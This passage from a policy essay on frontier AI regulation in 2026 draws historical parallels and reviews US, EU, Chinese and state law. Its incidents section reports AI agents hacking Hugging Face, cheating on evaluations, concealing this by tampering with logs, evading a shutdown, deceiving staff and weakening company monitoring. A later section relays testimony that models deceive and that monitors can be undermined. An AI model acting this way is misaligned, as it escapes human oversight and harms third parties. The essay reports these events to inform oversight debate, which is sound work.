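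Federal pressure may still have had some effect. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that dealt mainly with discrimination by AI systems in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court. The state replaced it in May 2026, before any ruling, with a law based on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the replacement dropped important testing requirements. The lawsuits cannot fully explain the change, because Colorado's governor had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it.

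The main proposal in Congress has come to restrict the states less over time. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Later that month, 203 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would require model reports, risk management, independent audits and incident reporting, with duties that vary by the developer's size. It would apply above 10²⁶ operations and bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

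On November 19 Trahan published an outline that would replace this bar with "floor preemption", under which a federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws remain in force. If Congress gave developers ten days to report an incident, that limit would override California's general 15-day limit, but New York's 72-hour limit would remain. Under full preemption, neither state could set its own deadline.

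The CCIA prefers a single national standard. Its president, Matt Schruers, gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the information they can use to do so. The group estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but nearly all of this is extra tax revenue that depends on the group's assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote HB 286, objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

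The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Trahan may go ahead with the bill without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new session begins in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

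### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty, so it is not binding regulation.

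In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to collect information from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The White House said in January 2024 that it was using the Act to compel developers to report safety test results. The department never completed a permanent rule, and Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025. The US government therefore had a form of compulsory disclosure for about a year, without a new law from Congress.

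### Disclosure, release and training

The table separates rules that require companies to disclose information from rules that limit what they may release. The last column shows the maximum penalty under each law for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion.

| Law | Must disclose | Can limit release | Must get permission to train | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose rules | Yes | Yes, after an official request | No | $600 million |
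| China, generative AI measures | Yes | Yes, before public launch | No | Varies |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Yes | Not by prior approval | No | About $20,000 |
| California, SB 53 | Yes | No | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Yes | No | No | $3 million for a repeat violation |

California's maximum fine for a single violation is 0.005 percent of this company's annual revenue, so it would hardly affect the company's finances. Bad publicity or a lawsuit that used the company's own reports as evidence might matter more. Disclosure can also help a government decide whether to impose stricter rules later, but it does not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model after describing the danger accurately.

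### How long did the rules take?

ChatGPT is the usual starting point because it brought large language models to the general public, but there are reasonable alternatives. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, an earlier model, on June 11, 2020, which is closer to first commercial use. It released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, and outside estimates suggest this was one of the first models above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The table gives the lag from each starting point, rounded to the nearest month.

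| Legal event | From GPT-3, 2020 | From ChatGPT, 2022 | From GPT-4, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures take effect, August 2023 | 38 | 9 | 5 |
| EU Act enters into force, August 2024 | 50 | 20 | 17 |
| EU general-purpose duties apply, August 2025 | 62 | 32 | 29 |
| California's SB 53 takes effect, January 2026 | 67 | 37 | 34 |
| South Korea's Act takes effect, January 2026 | 67 | 38 | 34 |
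| EU can enforce general-purpose duties, August 2026 | 74 | 44 | 41 |
| New York's RAISE Act takes effect, January 2027 | 79 | 49 | 46 |

The EU's lag can therefore be 17 months or 74, depending on the start and end dates chosen. The 20-month figure, from ChatGPT's release to the Act's entry into force, understates the delay, because developers of general-purpose models had no duties under the Act for another year and could not be fined for two years. It also leaves out legislators' work on the law before ChatGPT. The Commission first gained the power to fine a general-purpose developer 63 months after it proposed the Act.

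Regulators could sometimes act sooner by using older laws than by waiting for new ones. On March 31, 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company took the chatbot offline in Italy for about four weeks. The authority relied on the EU's general privacy law, which had applied since 2018. Similarly, in 1889 New York's judges used the old law of public nuisance to let the city cut down dangerous electric wires.

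By the end of November 2026, 48 months after ChatGPT's release, the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. Philbrick's August 2023 prediction that Congress would not act soon has held up so far, but China's measures took effect that same month.

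## Is frontier AI following the same pattern?

In some ways, frontier AI is following the path that railroads and cars took in the United States. By December 2026 its dangers were public knowledge, members of Congress had written detailed bills, and leading companies were asking for one national law, but Congress had not passed one. Some of the older laws followed a mass-casualty accident or a financial crash, but no AI accident had killed a large number of people, and the AI investment boom had not collapsed.

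### Where AI fits in Perez's theory

In a 2024 article for Project Syndicate, Carlota Perez argued that AI belongs to the computing revolution of the 1970s and is not a new technological revolution, because it depends on the internet, which depends on powerful microprocessors. She thinks it may be a third stage of that revolution, after computers and the internet. Her closest comparison is with plastics, which changed industries from textiles to construction midway through the age of oil and mass production.

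If Perez is right, governments are already late. The computing revolution is more than 50 years old, and investors have had plenty of time to find out what its technologies can do. Perez told Lebdioui in 2025 that it was "time for the state to come back proactively". In the same interview, however, she said that capitalism changes significantly only when it faces a major crisis. Her theory is therefore a better guide to what governments should do now than to when they will do it.

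The Financial Times columnist John Thornhill places AI earlier in the cycle. His column, reprinted in The Irish Times as *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025), describes what he calls a "manic installation phase". Perez told him, "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash". He also reports her view that the world has reached a new turning point, which in her scheme comes after installation. Both descriptions can be right only if AI is having its own boom within an older technological revolution.

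Many technology executives would say that AI has started a revolution of its own. In *Is AI the “Big Bang” or Merely a “Turning Point”?*, Battelle sides with Perez against this view and warns that these executives benefit from claiming it, since several of them use AI to argue for deregulation. If ChatGPT was the "big bang" of a new revolution in 2022, and installation again takes 20 to 30 years, the crash would come between 2042 and 2052.

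| Reading of AI | What should come next | What it implies for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Late part of the computing revolution | A golden age, if governments reform | Major reforms are overdue |
| Speculative boom | A crash, perhaps soon | Weak rules until the crash, then pressure to control finance and the largest companies |
| New revolution that began in 2022 | Two or three decades of experiment | Little regulation before the 2040s |

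The last row already looks wrong, because China, the EU and California all had binding rules for AI developers within four years of ChatGPT's release. Perez's own reading is harder to test. She thinks governments may miss their chance, so it would fit either a strong law passed tomorrow or no law. Thornhill's reading leads to the most definite prediction. The small fines in California and New York fit it so far, but a strong federal law passed while share prices were still high would count against it.

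Perez does not completely rule out a new revolution. She writes that electricity "certainly looked like a revolution" in the age of steel, and that steel had spread during the age of railways before it became central to the next surge. AI could similarly lead to a sixth revolution, perhaps in combination with biotechnology. People may therefore not know for several decades which row of the table was right.

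### The investment boom

Thornhill (2025) reported in *AI's double bubble trouble* that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would spend $750 billion on data centers in 2025 and 2026. Investors defended this as an industrial bubble, which leaves useful equipment behind, rather than a purely financial one. Thornhill thought both kinds of bubble were probably happening at once. By the end of 2025, the Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund had expressed alarm, and even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged a bubble, according to *When it all comes crashing down* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025).

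The warnings had grown more specific by November 2026. In a review, the European Central Bank pointed to record borrowing by technology companies, the collapse of an American hedge fund that had borrowed to invest in AI, and a sharp rise in stock-market listings, which often happens near a market's peak (TechCentral.ie's *ECB fears AI bubble and draws comparison with dotcom crash*). In the week that Anthropic was due to list its shares, at a hoped-for valuation of $1.3 trillion to $1.4 trillion, the bank's vice-president said investment in cloud and AI infrastructure could reach $5.5 trillion by 2030 (The Brussels Times' *The rush towards AI could prove costly for investors, ECB warns*).

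None of this amounts to a crash. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after its chief executive resigned on November 12, but that followed a scandal at one company, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. The warnings are good evidence that AI shares were expensive, but poor evidence about when they would fall. More than a year after Thornhill's October 2025 column, there had still been no crash.

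A crash might not lead to AI safety laws either. After 1929 Congress broke up electricity holding companies and regulated wholesale prices, but it left household wiring to states and cities. If AI companies defaulted on their debts, legislators might focus on accounting, borrowing and monopoly. They might also hesitate to impose new costs on an industry that was laying people off.

### The incidents of 2026

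An AI agent is a system that uses a model to choose actions, such as running code or opening web pages, and other software to carry them out. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a closed environment broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and code.

Chris Painter described the attack to a Senate subcommittee on September 30. He is president of Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that studies AI companies' models. He testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents had found ways to cheat on the tests, then spent days concealing this, partly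 by trying to interfere with logs.

Soham Mehta, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, gave a slightly different account to a panel in October. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that Mehta described a training run between May and July in which the agents used a software package manager as a message board. Mehta said they targeted Hugging Face for information about how OpenAI was evaluating them. He also said that Hugging Face had repelled the attack, while Painter said agents had compromised it.

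Companies and governments disclosed many more incidents over the next three months. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Google, Anthropic and Meta also confirmed failures to contain their agents. On September 23 Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government portal for health-insurance statistics in June. In a separate case on September 20, an automatic shutdown failed and a model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it manually.

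In October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had submitted a false tip about a homicide in Philadelphia, tried to get visas through a State Department website and avoided a fee for voter data in Georgia. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also covers an OpenAI report that agents doing internal coding work had tried to deceive staff and weaken the company's monitoring.

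These cases are strong evidence that the companies did not fully control their agents, but the known damage was small. None of these accounts mentions a death. The Australian portal published statistics, and the Georgia data were already public. In this respect the incidents were more like the Three Mile Island accident than the Armagh collision, because they alarmed experts but left little for most people to see.

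The public also learned about most of these incidents from the companies themselves, whereas a steamboat owner could not have hidden an explosion on the Ohio River. Senator Andy Kim warned at the September hearing that many AI incidents may never become public.

### What the breach led to

Parliament passed its railway brake law 79 days after the Armagh collision. OpenAI's technical report dates the Hugging Face attack to July 11–13, and the Senate subcommittee held its hearing 79 days after the attack ended. The table lists the main American responses in 2026. Many of them appear in the October roundup or in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

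| Date | Response | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| July 23 | House members introduced the FRONTIER Act | Not passed, and under revision |
| September 9 | Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI | Led to no law |
| September 9 | California set up systems to certify AI evaluators and register auditors | Signed into law |
| September | Senators tried to fast-track two AI safety bills | Blocked by Republican senators |
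| September 29 | Six companies signed the White House accord | Voluntary |
| September 29 | A legal group sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law | No ruling reported |
| September 30 | Senate subcommittee hearing | Ended without agreement on next steps |
| October 4 | President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" | Report due around February 2027 |
| October 15 | News broke of Federal Trade Commission subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic | Investigation continuing |
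| October 16 | Federal agencies published ten practices for handling incidents | Voluntary |

By December 4, 144 days after the attack, Congress had placed no new legal duties on developers. California did change its laws, but probably not because of the breach, since both bills dated from 2025. The lawsuit and the Federal Trade Commission's investigation rely on older law. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the breach may have widened it rather than started it.

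Work on the FRONTIER Act also began before the attack. Its sponsors had published a draft on June 4, more than a month earlier. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the 269-page draft would have required audits of leading developers twice a year. Unions and consumer advocates opposed its freeze on state laws, while a safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

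Congress therefore had a recognized problem and a detailed solution, but it lacked favorable politics, the third thing John Kingdon thought a new law needed. The minister responsible for British railways had backed the brake law of 1889, whereas in 2026 the US president dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" and promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry.

The administration accepted some oversight, though Trump and the Federal Trade Commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, objected to new compulsory rules. In June, before the attack, Trump had ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine frontier models before release, apparently because of cybersecurity risks, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that both men promised to enforce existing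 laws strictly.

After Trump called the voluntary September accord "morally binding", Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could simply stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). After meeting officials in early December, the companies did commit to hiring outside auditors by the end of the year and having an independent oversight committee meet by January 31, 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

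Some companies acted faster than Congress. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on September 25 and announced three days later that it would not release its newest model. It gave up more than any American law required, but it could end the pause whenever it chose, and its competitors did not have to join.

### Companies that want a national law

On June 2, before the breach, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) called for a federal law with annual independent audits, whistleblower protections and enforceable penalties. The most capable models would also need a government evaluation before release. But the evaluators could not block a model, and if they missed their deadline, the company could release it. In return, Congress would override state laws on the same risks.

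The July attack exposed a gap in the proposal. OpenAI suggested requiring companies to report serious safety incidents "involving deployed models". Its agents attacked Hugging Face during training or testing, so a law with that wording might not have required OpenAI to report the attack. The company did separately propose regular outside assessments of how developers use their most capable models internally.

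A draft bill that Anthropic circulated among a few congressional offices in October went further in one respect. It would have let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model that created a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, including California's SB 53.

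AI safety advocates criticized this as weaker than the FRONTIER Act, under which the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order without going to court first. The July attack fell far short of 50 casualties, so officials would have had to persuade a judge that something much worse was imminent. After the criticism, an Anthropic executive said the company would revise its wording on state law and reconsider the thresholds.

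The companies want a single law, as carmakers did in 1966. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast. A national company would understandably prefer one set of rules, and would also like them to be mild. Both proposals would replace existing state laws with strictly limited federal powers.

Ferguson offered a more suspicious explanation, accusing AI companies of "moat digging", or seeking regulation that would keep competitors out. He was responding to a September essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and for a narrow antitrust exemption that would let companies coordinate on safety. George Stigler's theory of regulation gives some reason to share this suspicion. But the FRONTIER Act applies only to developers who train models above a very high computing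 threshold, so it would put little direct burden on most small competitors.

Industry leaders disagreed. Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that companies already had strong reasons to move at a safe pace. British railways were similarly divided over brakes in 1889, and that division probably made them easier to regulate.

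Companies exert much of their influence on officials outside public proposals. Altman was due to meet Mark Warner, the Senate Intelligence Committee's top Democrat, days after the breach became public (Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat*), but Altman declined to testify at the September hearing. Lobbying's clearest success came in December 2025, when, after months of effort by Nvidia's chief executive, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

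### Voters, workers and data centers

Farmers and train crews organized against the railroads because they knew how the railroads were hurting them. People have organized against AI mainly over data centers and jobs. In November 2026, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Data centers are large and use a lot of electricity and sometimes water, so their neighbors can oppose them without understanding AI.

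These campaigns have already produced some laws. In September, California's governor signed seven bills on data centers' energy and water use, 13 on children's safety online, and one that stops employers from leaving decisions on firing and discipline to AI alone. He also vetoed several bills that unions wanted, including one that would have restricted replacing mental health workers with AI.

Crowell & Moring also cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a major or crucial influence on their choice for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, so voters worried about electricity bills would have given the same answer as voters worried about losing control of AI. The poll also does not show which laws voters want, but it does suggest that many politicians would now see a risk in ignoring AI.

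Utah Republican Doug Fiefia won his party's primary in June despite having opposed the White House on AI, beating a sitting state senator by 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent (Broadband Breakfast). Local issues may have decided the race. The administration had called his frontier AI bill "unfixable", but he plans to bring it back, according to Keith.

The November elections changed the politics more directly. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if every member voted. Republicans such as Hawley already support making developers pay for the harm their systems cause, but Hawley is at odds with much of his party.

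### How much officials know

American officials can test AI companies' finished products, but they have seen much less of what happens inside the laboratories. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Within 12 hours, each had produced information that could help someone plan a terrorist attack, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). OpenAI replied that the testers had used an old version. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the tests, plans hearings in the new Congress.

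For information about the July attack, by contrast, senators depended on the company's disclosures and on nonprofits such as METR. Parliament dealt with this problem early for railways by requiring inspections and accident reports from 1840. The United States has no federal equivalent for AI, although California now requires some reports. Some House members have formed an AI caucus that hopes to investigate incidents quickly, but it will rely on its members' contacts in industry and government.

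### Is AI changing too fast for law?

People often argue that AI is too exceptional for the older history to be a good guide, and each difference they claim needs its own examination. Electricity and genetic engineering also looked exceptional at first. In 1889 some New Yorkers were afraid to touch an electric doorbell, and in the 1970s many biologists feared that altered bacteria would escape from laboratories. Both technologies eventually came under fairly ordinary rules. But atomic bombs looked exceptional too, and Congress had good reason to treat them that way.

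AI has spread quickly. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by August 2025, less than three years after its release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, told the Senate subcommittee that companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. If he is right, AI might start speeding up its own development during the term of the Congress elected in November 2026.

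Governments can also act quickly, as China did with generative AI. Congress does not have to write every technical standard into a statute, and as early as 1871 it let a board update steamboat rules. Fast technical change makes detailed requirements outdated, but it has much less effect on a duty to report incidents or pay for damage.

This reply works best if change is fast but steady. If automated research sharply accelerated progress, even a well-run agency might fall behind between evaluations. Hobbhahn's two-year figure is a forecast, so it cannot settle the question, but it is a good reason to set up an agency before officials know exactly what it should require.

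### Could the lesson come too late?

Most of the safety laws in this history followed deaths, and society survived to learn from them. Anthropic has warned prospective investors that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If that is true, society might not survive to learn from an AI disaster. Hobbhahn called the incidents of 2026 "warning shots" and said, "Next time, we may not be so lucky."

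One reply is that smaller accidents will probably come first and give governments time to respond. How reassuring this is depends on how common those accidents are and whether governments act on them. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year of an AI disaster that society can recover from and a 1 percent chance of one it cannot. If every recoverable disaster led to a law that removed the danger, the chance of an irreversible disaster before such a law would be about 1 ÷ (10 + 1), or 9 percent. If only half did, it would be about 1 ÷ (5 + 1), or 17 percent.

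The figures are invented, but the example shows why the slow response to the July breach matters. Small incidents protect people only if they change what companies do. The breach contributed to a slowdown at OpenAI and Anthropic, but it has not yet led to a federal law.

Another reply is that past predictions of disaster were often exaggerated, as with recombinant DNA. This is a reason to doubt any particular forecast, but it is weaker evidence against irreversible harm in general, because people can only look back on disasters that someone survived. Some governments also acted before an accident, as Congress did with civilian atomic energy and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did with genetic research.

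### Borders and rivals

A company can offer a model worldwide almost immediately, but each legislature has power only over its own territory. When steamboats crossing state lines weakened state inspection laws, Congress could pass a federal law, but no world legislature exists to do the same for AI.

Countries can still set conditions for companies that want to sell in their markets. The EU, for example, can base its fines on a developer's worldwide turnover. Such conditions work less well when the harm comes from a laboratory abroad. Rules about selling AI in Australia would not have stopped a test in another country from reaching an Australian government website. Governments might instead agree on common rules, as they did for radio in 1906.

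Governments also have some control over the chips used to train models, because chips are physical goods that few companies make. Even so, Chinese developers got around American export limits by renting computing power in data centers abroad. On November 16, the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this loophole.

International rivalry makes many American politicians reluctant to regulate. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," Senator Joni Ernst said at the September hearing. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which had severely restricted the internet, would let AI agents run out of control. This is a good reason to expect Chinese rules on agents, but it does not show that China would slow its development of more capable models.

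Rivalry with China matters more for some rules than for others. A long pause might end the United States' lead, but an incident report or an outside audit would take up little of a large company's time. American policy has not always put that lead first. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. Stricter export controls could slow Chinese developers without slowing American ones, and leaders of both parties in the House now support adding them to the annual defense bill.

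Lord Harris made the same argument on behalf of British carmakers in 1896. But rivalry can also tighten rules. Fear that other countries would learn to build atomic bombs made the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 much stricter.

### Can anyone check that companies comply?

No test for frontier models is as reliable as the pressure test that steamboat inspectors used after 1852. Hobbhahn told senators that some models knowingly deceive people while pursuing other goals. Researchers had also seen an OpenAI model reason in a mixture of English and text that people could not fully understand. Hobbhahn said that training another model to translate that reasoning would be a "very brittle solution".

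Painter added that agents do too much, too quickly, for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. In the incident OpenAI reported in October, agents had weakened the monitoring. An inspector who relied on the company's logs might therefore see a false record even if the company was honest.

But the first steamboat inspectors had no proper test either, and Congress did not give them one for 14 years. Inspectors can also check a company's precautions even when they cannot judge its model. In their voluntary practices of October 16, federal agencies advised developers to limit agents' access to tools and networks and to keep monitoring systems out of the agents' reach. An inspector could check whether a developer had done both. Good precautions would not prove that a model was safe, but in several of the 2026 incidents, agents got through barriers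 that developers had expected to hold.

Another option is to make companies pay for any harm, whether or not they took precautions. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, recommended this to the subcommittee for when agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. He noted that criminal law usually requires proof of human intent, which may not exist when an agent acts on its own. The October panel also discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires nuclear operators to carry insurance and limits what they pay after an accident.

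Liability would be of little use after a disaster too large for any company or insurer to cover. For smaller incidents, it has the advantage that a court could decide who should pay without understanding how a model works. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have proposed a law that would let victims sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking.
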